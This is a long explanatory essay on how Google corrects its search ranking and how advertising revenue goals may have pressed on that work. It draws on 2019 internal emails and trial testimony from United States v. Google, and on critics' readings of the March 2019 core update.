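# How commercial incentives limit a search engine's correction of its own ranking

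## How Google corrects its ranking and how search earns money

A search engine is a program that takes a typed query and returns links to web pages, ideally with the most useful ones first. Google, founded in 1998, runs the largest. Its engineers rank pages by things a computer can count, such as links and clicks, and change these measures when website owners learn to manipulate them. People often cite this long history of repair to support the hopeful view that a bad measure can stay useful as long as somebody keeps fixing it. But Google also sells advertising on the same page as the results and sets itself targets for advertising revenue. An antitrust case made many of its internal documents public, which makes it possible to examine how far selling advertising interferes with correcting the ranking.

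### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The ruling in that case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), describes how Google search works. A crawler (a program that follows links from page to page) copies as much of the web as it can into an index of hundreds of billions of pages. When somebody types a query, software corrects the spelling, adds synonyms and retrieves tens of thousands of candidate pages. It scores several hundred of these closely and shows the best ten or so. These unpaid links are called organic results.

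Nobody can measure usefulness directly for billions of queries a day, so the scoring uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for usefulness. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who spent years on ranking, listed the basic ones in a conversation that became a trial exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). They are the links that point to a page, the words on it, and how long earlier visitors stayed there before returning to the results. Google combines them into an estimate of how well a page fits the query. A separate page-quality score, which mostly doesn't depend on the query, estimates whether the site is trustworthy.

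PageRank, Google's original ranking method, built on the idea that each link to a page is a kind of vote for it. If a thousand people write web pages about bicycle repair and most of them link to the same guide, those links are a decent sign of quality, because the people who made them have no reason to flatter the guide. But people noticed that a high place on Google brings customers. A shop with a mediocre guide can buy a few thousand links, or set up a few hundred sites that link to it, and rank above the better guide without improving its own. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

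Google still uses PageRank, but Kim described the present version as a signal of distance from a known good source, and as one of the inputs to page quality. By that measure, links bought in bulk from worthless sites should do little for a page. Link buyers therefore have a reason to seek links from trusted sites instead, since one such link should help a lot.

### The correction loop

Repairs like this follow a cycle called the correction loop. Someone finds a case where a proxy no longer matches the goal it stands for, changes the proxy, and repeats the process when the next failure appears.

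Google's corrections to its ranking usually start with a complaint. Around 2008, people complained about content farms, companies that Kim said paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. The pages contained the right words, so a signal that matches words did not mark them down. Kim started a page quality team to work out which sources were authoritative. He said that after seventeen years of work, page quality is still what people complain about most, and that AI is making the problem worse.

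A poor measurement can also prompt Google to make a correction. In 2017 Google compared its speed with that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For certain popular queries, Google's results page took more than three seconds to load a quarter of the time, and Bing's first result arrived sooner in 98% of cases. Google set up a programme called Project Folly to cut the delay, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that it succeeded. Although the project dealt with speed rather than ranking, it followed the same pattern of measuring a shortfall and assigning people to fix it.

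Next, an engineer proposes a change. For most signals, the engineer runs a regression on page contents, user clicks and labels from human raters. This fits a curve that sets how much the signal should count at each level and where it should start to matter. In the extreme case, the engineer picks the midpoint by hand after looking at the data. People at Google call such signals hand-crafted, and Kim said that almost all signals are of this kind, apart from a couple built on language models.

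Human raters paid by Google then judge how well the results serve a query, and Google uses their judgments to compute a quality score called IS, for "information satisfaction". Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, testified at the trial that dropping Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point, so an ordinary ranking change presumably moves it very little. The score is also a proxy, because raters didn't type the query, don't need the answer, and are guessing at what would have satisfied the person who typed it. And since engineers use rater labels to fit many of the ranking signals, a change can score well partly because it was fitted to raters' preferences.

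Google also tests a new ranking in live experiments, giving it to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of everyone still on the old one. It looks at which results people click, how quickly they return to the results page, how long they hover over a link and how they scroll. A quick return often means that the page disappointed, but it can also mean that the person wanted a phone number and got it. Clicks, like rater labels, have already gone into the ranking. A signal called Navboost records which pages people clicked for which queries over the past 13 months, so the live test partly checks the ranking against the same kind of behaviour that shaped it. Thirteen months of Google's click data equals more than 17 years of Bing's, according to expert testimony that the court accepted.

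The last step is the launch decision. People at Google look at the rater scores and the live results, and either release the change to everyone or send it back. This takes judgment because raters may prefer a version that live users click on less. Someone must then decide which group to believe and how much loss on one measure is acceptable for a gain on the other. The corrector is whoever decides when and how a proxy changes, which for web search is the search company.

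### How a search earns money

Google charges nobody for searching. It sells advertisements, mostly text ads, which look much like organic results and sit above them under the word "Sponsored". Advertisers choose the search terms they want and compete in a split-second auction each time someone types a matching query. They pay only if the person clicks. Revenue from search ads is therefore a product of four numbers:

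**revenue = searches × ads shown per search × share of ads clicked × price per click**

Google earns nothing from about 80% of searches because they carry no ads. It shows ads only where it sees commercial intent, which it judges by whether any advertiser is willing to pay. At that rate, 200 of every 1,000 searches carry ads. The other figures in this example are hypothetical. If each of those 200 pages shows three text ads, Google shows 600 ads, an average of 0.6 per search across all 1,000. If people click one ad in twenty, Google gets 30 clicks and, at $2 per click, earns $60.

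Because the terms multiply, a 5% rise in any one of them raises revenue by 5% if the others stay the same. Five percent more searches of the same kind would bring in $63. A fourth ad on each page, the most Google's policy allows for text ads, would bring in $80 if people clicked on it as often as on the others, but it would bring in less because people click less on ads further down. Ad load is how many ads Google shows for a given number of searches, and how prominently it shows them. The auction sets the price per click, though Google has some influence over the price through its controls over the auction. Query growth is the rise in the number of searches, and it is the term closest to the ranking engineers' work. The US District Court for the District of Columbia said that more users mean more queries, more queries mean more auctions, and more auctions mean more revenue.

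Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. Search ads brought in about 66% of the company's revenue, according to an internal document.

The quality of the organic results affects revenue only indirectly, through the terms in the formula, which it can raise or lower. Somebody who gets a good answer may come back tomorrow with another question, which adds a search. A poor answer can also add a search if the person tries again with different words, or it can lead them to click an ad because the free links look no better. A ranking team that gets credit for more searches has a reason to want people to return with new questions, but a simple count doesn't separate those searches from repeated attempts at the same question.

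### Who corrects the corrector

Goodhart's law describes a fixed measure that people learn to exploit. According to the argument from continual correction, a proxy can always be wrong and still do its job if engineers repair it faster than publishers can exploit it. Google's own staff have said something close to this. An internal document on its newer ranking systems called learning from user feedback "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years", and Kim said that engineers build signals by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Even the court that ruled against Google called its search engine the best in the industry, which gives the argument some support. But the argument holds only if the company making the corrections wants what the proxy stands for. A company that also wants revenue may be slow to fix a fault that earns it money, and nothing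 in the correction process would reveal the delay to anyone outside the company.

Kim's remarks call for a little caution because he spoke with Google's lawyers and an expert witness present, when Google faced a possible order to share its data with rivals. He had reason to emphasize how much skill the signals take and how easily a competitor could copy them. His point about knowing what to fix also applies best to the older signals. Deep-learning systems are harder to understand, as Nayak testified, and Google keeps its traditional signals partly for that reason. This difficulty is an engineering limit that would exist even if Google had no interest in revenue.

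In 2019, colleagues of Prabhakar Raghavan proposed that Google copy the privacy practices of DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. Raghavan then ran Google's advertising business and did not take over search until the following year. He told the court that he had asked for data on how the change would affect users and "our ability to build a good search and search ad system". That is an ordinary request for an executive, but it means he considered the advertising business as well as users when evaluating a change to search.

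This evidence comes from *United States v. Google*. The Justice Department and 11 states sued on 20 October 2020, another group of 38 states filed a companion suit that December, and Judge Amit Mehta tried the two together over nine weeks from September to November 2023. On 5 August 2024 he ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and the text ads that go with it, chiefly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers and cost it more than $26 billion in 2021. He issued his remedies decision in September 2025. PPC Land's *google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* dates the final judgment to 5 December 2025 and Google's notice of appeal to 16 January 2026. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own notices on 3 February because they thought the remedies too mild, according to Bloomberg Law's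 *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google maintains in its opening brief that it won its customers "fair and square", as quoted in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*. In early October both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December, Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court instead scheduled the argument for January 2027, Perlman (2026) reported on 23 November in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. The finding of liability stands while the appeal is pending, but it isn't final.

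None of the holdings is about how Google ranks organic results, but the trial produced evidence on the subject. To show that the default contracts hurt rivals, the plaintiffs argued that the contracts deprived rivals of user data, so they had to explain in open court what Google does with such data. The judge admitted more than 3,500 exhibits, many of them internal emails and slides not written for publication. The record is incomplete because Google failed to preserve some of its employees' chat messages. The Justice Department and its co-plaintiff states asked for sanctions, but the judge imposed none. A reversal on appeal would change Google's legal position but not the content of the emails, which include a series from early 2019, when Google declared an internal emergency over search revenue.

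## What the trial record shows about the 2019 revenue emergency

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's advertising group, emailed senior colleagues that he and another manager were calling a code yellow for search revenue. A code yellow is Google's term for an urgent problem to which it temporarily reassigns staff. Dischler wrote that the daily numbers had been steadily weak and that the quarter would probably end well behind plan. He asked everyone to keep the message within the group, partly because investors didn't have the information and partly because Google took pride in not asking its teams to worry about revenue. Darin Fisher, a leader of Google's Chrome browser team, forwarded the email to Ben Gomes, the head of search, and the forwarded copy became a trial exhibit, Fisher and Dischler's *Search revenue code yellow* (2019).

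Dischler gave three causes. Query growth was far behind forecast, particularly on desktop computers, and Chrome might be contributing to that. The company was releasing its revenue-raising changes slightly later than the year before. Some advertisers and industries were also weak, including US financial services and cars. Dischler named managers to speed up the launches and the sales work. He asked Gomes and Fisher for "a single owner" from Search and Chrome who would urgently investigate the weak query growth.

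Press accounts describe a bigger mobilization than Dischler requested in his email. According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report from the trial, Google reassigned engineers from both teams to work out why queries had slowed. That may have happened over the following weeks, but in the email Dischler asked only for one owner for the analysis, and he didn't ask Search to change anything. Fisher already suspected that the cause was Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10 after the holiday sales of new computers. If he was right, Google was losing searches because people had switched browsers, and better ranking would have done little about it.

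The core team was to meet every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Dischler set two conditions for ending the code yellow: revenue had to match the forecast for at least a week, and the team had to believe that it would fully meet the launch targets in its revenue OKRs ("objectives and key results", the goals that Google's teams set themselves and later grade). Neither condition concerned the quality of search results, and the team could meet both without learning why queries were weak.

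### The dispute over growth targets

By then Gomes had spent several days arguing about growth targets with Nick Fox, the head of product for search, and Shashi Thakur, who led much of its engineering. Their emails, *Getting ridiculous* by Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019), start on 1 February, after a meeting where finance staff asked Search to aim for more daily desktop users, about two million more in the United States and one million more in Germany. The increase was tiny next to the headline target of 1.85 billion. Finance staff argued that the sales teams' quotas were based on having those users, and that it would look bad for Search to aim lower than the revenue plan required.

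Thakur refused to sign up. He wrote that Search had no setting that would produce a given number of users, whereas the advertising group could adjust a model until it delivered the revenue they wanted. Ads adjusted RPM, the revenue per thousand searches, which is $60 in the earlier example. Thakur added that Google's founders had a good reason to separate search from ads, and he asked whether the three of them could take the matter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. That evening Kristen Gil, who was on the finance side of the exchange, warned him that Ads was considering a code yellow.

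Fox tried to explain Ads' frustration by comparing Google to a factory whose revenue equals price times quantity. Ads was responsible for the price of the widgets and worked on it very systematically. Search was responsible for the quantity, and Ads didn't think Search was doing enough to raise it. Fox agreed that it wasn't, because Search's goal was neither revenue nor the number of queries. He still thought Search had the right approach. He noted that Ads' methods had brought strong revenue growth, but also two and a half screens of ads on some phone searches.

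Gomes was less sure of his view. Many of the advertising group's small changes were meant to raise revenue without making users worse off, and he found that aim a bit strange for organic results. But he conceded that similar changes might be useful in search if they made people use the product more.

Thakur answered with a comparison to a shopping mall, in which each store is a task that brings somebody to Google, each product the person looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The Search team wanted people to come back to the mall often. It also wanted each store visit to be quick, which could mean fewer products viewed and fewer bought. He expected more visits and more purchases over the long run, but in the short run a better search engine might produce fewer queries. He told Gomes and colleagues that they could not "finely optimize for queries" without giving up the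 work on making searches efficient.

This was awkward because the company was about to publish its goals internally, including a 2% increase in 2019 in commercial queries, the kind most likely to carry ads. On 4 February Thakur proposed a softer version, with compounded growth by 2021 and, in the meantime, more variety in the tasks people used Google for. A colleague, Ellen West, then had the growth figure removed because she was afraid that it would leak and that investors would come to expect it.

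The company-wide goals no longer included the figure, but the dispute with Ads continued. Fox reported that Dischler was unhappy with the change. Fox also asked why they had moved away from 2%, and suggested that Search count only the changes that added queries and leave out those that saved people a search. He believed Ads already did something similar by adding up the measured effects of its own launches and ignoring other changes in revenue. Thakur objected that the two kinds of change worked against each other in the same product, for the same user. He also admitted that the 1% and 2% figures were based on a sense of the opportunity, and that nobody had worked out which projects would deliver them. He wrote that much of the planning for growth the year before had been "disconnected from reality".

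Late on 5 February, about twelve hours after Dischler declared the code yellow, Fox asked whether this was simply their job now, since they were responsible for search, search was the company's main source of revenue, and revenue was weak. Fox also asked how Search had dealt with this in the past.

Gomes replied on 6 February that he tended to agree with Thakur that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought it was good to aspire to more queries and more users, but that Search was becoming too involved with ads for the good of the product and the company. He wrote that Search could help investigate a loss of queries but should not help with a loss of revenue. It might also turn down some of the work altogether, and he gave desktop revenue and even desktop query growth as doubtful cases. He wanted more attention on keeping users for the long run and on privacy, where DuckDuckGo was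 challenging Google. He ended by saying that he could be persuaded either way, but was getting concerned that "growth is all we are thinking about".

In *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*, Goodwin dates these remarks to March, along with a much angrier draft. The timing matters a little because Gomes was still open to persuasion in February, when he was reacting to joint targets and the first day of an emergency. By March the emergency was over, and the head of advertising was asking for more.

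### The draft that Gomes did not send

The code yellow ended in its seventh week, when the advertising team reported that it had met both exit conditions. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran advertising, wrote to Gomes and credited the recovery to "heroic RPM engineering", meaning that his group had raised the revenue from each thousand searches. He warned that queries were still weak and that, at this rate, Google would badly miss its full-year plan unless it took "drastic steps on the query side" to increase the number of searches.

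Gomes wrote a reply and sent it to Fox and Thakur for comment. The exhibit list on the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) dates his email to 23 March 2019. Lawyers later read much of it aloud in court, so the wording is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Gomes wrote that he was annoyed, for himself and on behalf of his team. He said that, apart from the people working on Google's voice assistant, most of the search staff were already on projects aimed at growth, so many that he worried Search was investing too little in research and speculative ideas.

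He then turned to drastic steps, writing that Search could quite easily raise queries in the short term in ways that were bad for users. The Star quotes his three examples: turning off spelling correction, turning off ranking improvements, and placing refinements all over the page. Without spelling correction, somebody who mistypes a word has to search again. With worse ranking, people rephrase their question when the right page doesn't come up. Refinements are suggestions for narrower searches, and clicking on one makes another query. In each case people would search more without having more questions, and Google could sell ads on some of the extra searches.

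Gomes was not recommending any of this. He wrote that the company should discuss it if it wanted to do so, and that "the easy ways are almost all bad". He also objected more generally to using the number of queries to decide which changes to release, which he expected to have a "subtly bad effect" even if everybody had agreed not to do the bad things. He didn't explain why in the passages that the lawyers read, but Thakur's mall suggests a reason. If a team had two good ideas and one would save people a second search, a query target would give the team a reason to release the other first.

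### Gomes under cross-examination

Google called Gomes as a defence witness to describe how it had improved search. David Dahlquist of the Justice Department cross-examined him about the emails on the afternoon of 31 October 2023.

Dahlquist asked whether Google tried to keep search separate from ads. Gomes said no, explaining that the separation only means an advertiser cannot pay to change the ranking of organic results. Otherwise, the two groups work on the same page and create one product. This is narrower than the firewall that The Star describes, which would keep the advertising team from influencing search engineers. On Gomes's account, a conversation about joint growth targets would not breach the separation.

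He was reluctant to link queries to revenue. Dahlquist asked him whether Google used query growth in its revenue targets. He referred Dahlquist to the ads team and said he had not been involved in revenue targets. When asked whether more queries mean more revenue, he first replied that the ad system is complicated and that he assumed so. Dahlquist pressed him on what he knew from his work at Google, and he answered "Sure."

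Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the February email was part of a subtle discussion of how Search and Ads should set goals for a product they shared. He said he had never liked plain query counts as a measure of growth, because some changes that are good for users reduce queries. He had written the email at six in the morning, he said, in a moment of frustration when agreeing on goals had become contentious. He explained that the line about DuckDuckGo was partly about marketing, since DuckDuckGo was advertising heavily against Google at the time. He also rejected the suggestion that Ads cared about the short run and Search about the long run. He said both wanted to keep users, and there was "no difference in what our incentives are".

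The emails support much of this. The thread is about targets for users and queries, and Gomes expresses his dislike of query counts in both of his messages. They fit the claim about incentives less well. Thakur had written in February that the whole discussion came down to short-term versus long-term objectives, and that Ads could optimize much better for the short term. Gomes had thought the difference large enough to propose that Search help with lost queries but not with lost revenue.

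Gomes gave two answers about the March draft that are hard to reconcile. He first said that the growth projects served more of people's needs and so raised queries, and that Google could not grow queries directly except by doing a better job with search. Dahlquist then read him his own sentence about raising queries easily in ways that were bad for users. Gomes replied that he would never consider doing those things and could not imagine Google doing them, and that he had listed "things that we would never do, like turning off spell correction". This second answer implies that Google did have easy ways to raise queries, though he considered them unthinkable. He said he had offered to discuss whether the company wanted to use such methods out of annoyance.

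He also took back some of what he had written about staffing. He said that most of the ranking teams were working on ideas that might or might not succeed, and that he had exaggerated when he complained that nearly everyone was on growth projects. He had read Raghavan's email as an accusation that Search had not done enough, and wanted to show that it was doing a lot.

Gomes did not believe he had ever sent the draft, which he wrote to vent his annoyance. He and Raghavan later agreed to replace the query count with SUN, a measure that counts a group of similar searches in one visit as a single need. The Star reports that they settled this when they met, but Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he didn't know whether they had agreed in a meeting or some other way. Google's lawyers asked him no further questions after the cross-examination.

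Gomes's statement that Google would never have done these things deserves some weight because it agrees with the draft, a private message to two close colleagues, not written with a court in mind, in which he had already called the easy methods bad. The oath is not the reason to give it weight, since he was testifying for his employer more than four years later. The agreement between the two is good evidence of what Gomes himself would have refused to do. It is weaker evidence about Raghavan, who succeeded him as head of search in 2020 and who had asked for drastic steps without naming any in the passages read in court.

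### The shared goal and the request to Chrome

The next document by date is *Google 2019 Commercial OKR*, a presentation of 26 April 2019 and the only April presentation from that year on the U.S. Department of Justice's exhibit list. The commercial OKR was the goal that Search and Ads had fought over in February. By the evening of 4 February, its wording committed Google to becoming an essential part of how people act on commercial intent, with at least four in-depth features for particular kinds of shopping or service in Search and at least one each in YouTube and Chrome. The goal no longer included a growth figure, but the planners still named the heads of search and advertising, Gomes and Raghavan, as joint owners, along with "Susan", presumably Susan Wojcicki, who ran YouTube.

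Within a few days of that presentation, the shortage of queries came up again, this time as a problem for Chrome. Dischler's *Important SQV Update* (2019) contains the emails, dated 30 April to 3 May. SQV evidently stands for search query volume.

When somebody starts typing in Chrome's address bar, which Google calls the omnibox, Chrome suggests web addresses and searches. Picking an address takes the person straight to the site, while picking a search opens a Google results page, which adds a query and may show ads. The order and appearance of these suggestions therefore affect how many searches Google receives, even if its ranking of web pages stays the same.

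Seven months earlier, Chrome had released changes to the omnibox that reduced the number of searches. All the teams concerned, including Ads, had approved the changes beforehand, and the loss was the size everyone had expected. Now the teams were discussing whether to undo them. Anil Sabharwal, who spoke for Chrome, wrote on 30 April that everybody agreed a reversal would be worse for users. When Chrome had removed the changes for a small group in an experiment, some of those users reported it on Reddit as a bug. A reversal also risked bad press during Google's annual developer conference the following week.

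Sabharwal offered other ways to find the queries. Chrome would release two improvements to search suggestions the next day. Gomes explained at the trial that one, called tail suggest, completes queries nobody has typed before. Chrome would also start experiments with what Sabharwal called search ranking in the omnibox, by which he meant showing more searches among the suggestions and nudging them towards the top. Two more features would follow over the next few weeks. In return, he asked to hold off on the reversal.

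He conceded that if Chrome had known earlier what it knew by then, it would probably not have released the omnibox changes until it could balance them with others that brought in queries. From then on, some launches would add queries and others would lose them, but the net result should be a gain. This concession may matter more than the list, because under that rule a change that everyone considered better for users could have to wait if it reduced Google searches.

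Fox roughly calculated the annual revenue lost to the omnibox changes and found it meaningful (the public copy omits the figures). He agreed that the changes made users better off but doubted that they mattered much to people's experience of Chrome. His main worry about reversing them was that Sabharwal's team would resent it and might do less to raise queries in future. Dischler wanted to recover the queries that Google had been losing since the third quarter of 2018, and had no preference about the method. He proposed listing the options and choosing those that reached the target with the least harm. Sabharwal asked him how much harm to user experience, long-term retention and his team's motivation was acceptable. Later on 1 May he proposed releasing the first improvements immediately and deciding about the reversal after the conference.

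Two days later Dischler asked them to move faster. Google was short on queries, and short on revenue too even though Ads was ahead with its launches. If Google missed the plan, he wrote on 3 May, the sales team would miss its quota for a second quarter in a row and the company would again fall short of investors' expectations. The team had evidently missed its first-quarter quota even though the code yellow had ended with both of its conditions met. Dischler thought the best chance of making the quarter was an "injection" of queries from Chrome as soon as possible. He reminded his colleagues that another fall in the share price would hurt morale among staff who lived in expensive places. He also wrote that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and had held back from pushing harder because he didn't want to poison any team's culture. Then he asked whether they should reconsider the reversal,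 or whether Chrome could make some quick changes that they knew would raise queries.

When Dischler suggested "other ranking tweaks", he almost certainly meant changes to the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar, the omnibox. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, took the phrase as a request to adjust organic results for the sake of ad revenue. The phrase alone can bear that meaning, and Gomes and Fox, who were in a position to change web results, received copies of the email. But Dischler addressed it to Sabharwal and put the phrase between two other suggestions about the browser: adding space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page, and finding other entry points for searches. The word "other" also implies that they had already discussed some ranking tweaks, and the only ones in the thread are Sabharwal's experiments with the order of omnibox suggestions. Moving searches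 up that list would raise queries quickly and predictably, as Dischler wanted.

One request in the same email involved the results page, or at least something close to it. Dischler wrote that Search was working with Ads to speed up a new phone layout so that it would launch by the end of May, in a quarter when Ads needed the revenue. In February, Gomes had thought that Search should stay out of that kind of work. Dischler expected the layout to be "very revenue positive", but he didn't describe it or write that Search had designed it to make money.

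### Who asked for what

The emails and the testimony establish the following requests:

- **1 February:** Finance staff asked Search to raise its targets for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Thakur refused.
- **5 February:** Dischler asked Search and Chrome for one owner to analyse the weak query growth.
- **By 23 March:** Raghavan told Gomes that the full-year plan would need drastic steps on queries. Gomes drafted a reply that called the easy methods almost all bad but offered to discuss them, and he apparently never sent it.
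- **30 April to 3 May:** Dischler asked Chrome for more queries and raised the possibility of undoing omnibox changes that users were better off with. The thread ends before anyone decides.
- **By 3 May:** Search was working with Ads to speed up a phone layout that would raise revenue.

These documents contain no example of anyone changing organic ranking, or asking for a change, to raise revenue. The closest are the ranking improvements that Gomes imagined turning off, which he gave as an example of harm, and Dischler's ranking tweaks, which concerned the browser. This evidence comes from a few email threads and one witness, so it can't rule out a request made elsewhere.

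Peter Schottenfels, Google's spokesman at the time of the trial, told reporters that neither Google's ad systems nor the ads it shows for a query affect the organic results. The emails don't contradict him, but his denial doesn't address Gomes's objection, which was to a growth target. A target could influence which ranking changes engineers work on and release, even if no ad system affects the results.

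## Three readings of the record

Nobody in the published emails asks for worse ranking, and people who have followed the case draw three conclusions from the record. Critics think revenue goals still came to control how Google corrected its ranking. Google and at least one of its ranking engineers think the separation of search from advertising, along with the company's interest in keeping its users, protected that work. The government's case and the court's ruling support a third view, that a company without serious rivals can let quality slip, whatever anyone intends, because it loses little by doing so.

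### Revenue goals took over

The critics can quote Google's founders. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were doctoral students at Stanford and had no advertisers when they described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix on advertising, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by it to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

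On Brin and Page's prototype, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked highly because of its PageRank score, but a company selling phone ads would have had trouble justifying the result to its advertisers. Brin and Page described several ways in which advertising money could affect results. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the resulting uproar contributed to its failure. A company could also slightly raise the scores of friendly firms and lower those of competitors, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for searches on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that name, which it might not have needed if the ranking had been better.

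The airline case is the closest to the later argument about Google because it doesn't require anyone to tamper with the ranking. The engineers may not have noticed the fault, or may have given it low priority, and the company had no financial reason to hurry them. Brin and Page thought the problem was general, since people who find what they want in the free results need fewer ads. They acknowledged that some advertisers would always pay, such as those with a new product or trying to win customers from a rival. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and stayed in the academic realm. Their argument about incentives was informed by their understanding of the technology, but it can't establish how Google behaved once it had those incentives itself.

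In *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, published in April 2024, the technology newsletter writer Ed Zitron argued that advertising had won. He relied largely on the order of events. The advertising group declared its code yellow on 5 February 2019. On 12 March Google released a core update, its term for a broad revision of the ranking, and sites that earlier updates had pushed down began to regain traffic. The emergency ended on 22 March. The following year Raghavan, who had demanded more queries, replaced Gomes, who had objected. In a sentence beginning "While I'm guessing", Zitron concluded that Google had probably responded to the emergency by undoing changes that kept the results good.

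Google called the claim about the update "baseless speculation" in a statement published by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2024). It said that it had designed the update, like all its core updates, to improve results, and that it had not rolled back its quality or anti-spam protections. Zitron's *In Response To Google* answered that the trade press had noticed at the time that the update resembled a rollback. He cited a figure that 75% of the sites that gained had lost in 2018, and asked what that was if not a rollback. He also pointed to Dischler's email asking whether to reconsider "a rollback".

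The email doesn't support his reading. Dischler wrote it on 3 May, seven weeks after the update, and was referring to a rollback of Chrome's address-bar changes.

The 75% figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from Sistrix (2019), a company that tracks how visible websites are in search results. Sistrix listed 20 sites that had gained visibility in the United Kingdom and noted that the big updates of 2018 had "also affected" 75% of them, which could mean that they rose or fell. Search Engine Journal's *Data Confirms Why Google March 2019 Update Feels Like a Rollback* (2019) reported that 75% had previously lost visibility, and Zitron quoted that version. Sistrix also found that earlier core updates had affected 70% of the sites that lost visibility in March. Many of the same sites seem to move whenever Google revises its ranking, and Sistrix guessed that Google was working on the same parameters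 again. The Search Engine Journal article also called an actual rollback "highly unlikely", as Zitron acknowledged.

Searchmetrics, another tracking company, had better evidence for a reversal. Search Engine Land's *Early data on Google March 2019 Core Update show an interesting pattern* (2019) reported its finding that most of the sites losing visibility in the United States had been winners the previous August. Searchmetrics' founder, Marcus Tober, thought Google had obviously reverted some changes. A third company, RankRanger, didn't see enough evidence for that in its own data. Search Engine Land's *SEOs show mixed results following Google March 2019 core update* (2019) described a survey of site owners in which 56% of those who answered the question said they had recovered from an earlier update. Search Engine Land had emailed the survey to more than 300 people who had answered its survey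 on the August update, so it probably reached an unusual number of people with old losses to recover. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) concluded at the time that many sites had seen reversals but that Google had not simply restored old code.

So Google may well have reversed part of its August changes, but that doesn't necessarily mean quality fell. A correction can overshoot, and the next one should undo some of the excess. The lists of winners and losers don't show which happened here. In Britain the largest gain on Sistrix's list went to draxe.com, a natural-health site, but the RSPCA and the Kennel Club gained too. In the United States, The Atlantic and The New Yorker lost nearly half their visibility while BuzzFeed gained. A critic could cite that as evidence of lower quality, and a defender could cite it as evidence that Google had been showing magazine articles to people who wanted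 something else.

The timing is less striking than it seems. *The March 12, 2019 Google Core Algorithm Update* (2019), by the search consultancy GSQi, counted three broad core updates in 2018, the last in late September, and its author had been waiting for another since. If Google spaced three updates evenly through a year, a 45-day period such as the code yellow would contain one about 37% of the time by chance. By March, more than five months had passed since the last update, so the chance was presumably higher.

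An email that Zitron quotes is also a problem for the claim that Google damaged its ranking to make people search more. Ten days after the update, as the code yellow ended, Google's head of advertising, Raghavan, complained that weak query growth had "continued without mitigation". If Google had damaged its ranking for this purpose, he seems not to have known, and he hadn't seen any benefit. One could reply that ten days is too short for people to change their habits, but the code yellow was about the current quarter.

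The timing can establish that Google had a motive and an opportunity, and it can help an investigator decide which records to request. The useful ones would be the rater scores and live test results for the March update, and the reasons people gave for launching it. Zitron is right that Google could settle much of the matter by publishing them. Google answered with a denial and some trial testimony, so his guess remains unproven, but outsiders can't rule it out.

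### The change of leadership

Zitron treats the appointment of Raghavan in June 2020 as the end of a story in which a manager from advertising drove out the man who had defended search. Pichai gave a friendlier account in a memo to staff, reprinted in Search Engine Land's *Google promotes Prabhakar Raghavan to lead Search, replacing Ben Gomes*. He wrote that Gomes, after 20 years at Google, had mentioned being ready for new challenges, and would move to education products while remaining an adviser to Search. Raghavan also had a background in search. He had written a standard textbook on it, taught the first course on it in Stanford's computer science department, and worked on it at IBM and Yahoo. Search Engine Roundtable described him at the time as "more of a search guy than an ad guy".

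Zitron is unimpressed by Raghavan's career, noting that Yahoo's share of searches fell from 30.4% when Raghavan arrived to 13.4% in May 2012. But many things went wrong at Yahoo, and we can't infer from its market share what Raghavan did to Google's ranking eight years later. We also can't tell from a polite memo why Pichai moved Gomes. About fifteen months passed between Gomes's unsent draft and his departure, enough time for reasons unrelated to the emails to arise.

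We do know how the reporting lines changed. Bloomberg (2020) reported that the search and advertising product teams would both answer to Raghavan, with Dischler running advertising under him. In 2019 Thakur had been able to refuse a target and suggest taking the dispute to Pichai. After June 2020 a similar dispute would have reached Raghavan first, and he had been on the advertising side of the 2019 dispute. Search Engine Land described the combined structure as a return to an arrangement Google had used several years earlier. Raghavan kept the job until October 2024, when he became chief technologist, according to MediaPost's *Google Names New Search, Ads Lead, Raghavan Becomes Chief Technologist*.

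One version of the critics' argument does not need an individual to blame. In a passage quoted in *Suckage begins here* (2024), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that dominant companies share their gains while a market is growing and turn to "extractive techniques" when growth slows. The events of 2019 fit this fairly well, because the emergency began when query growth fell behind forecast. But O'Reilly's main complaint is that Google replaced organic results with advertising, and a company can do that without making its ranking worse, by putting more ads above it.

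### Altered queries

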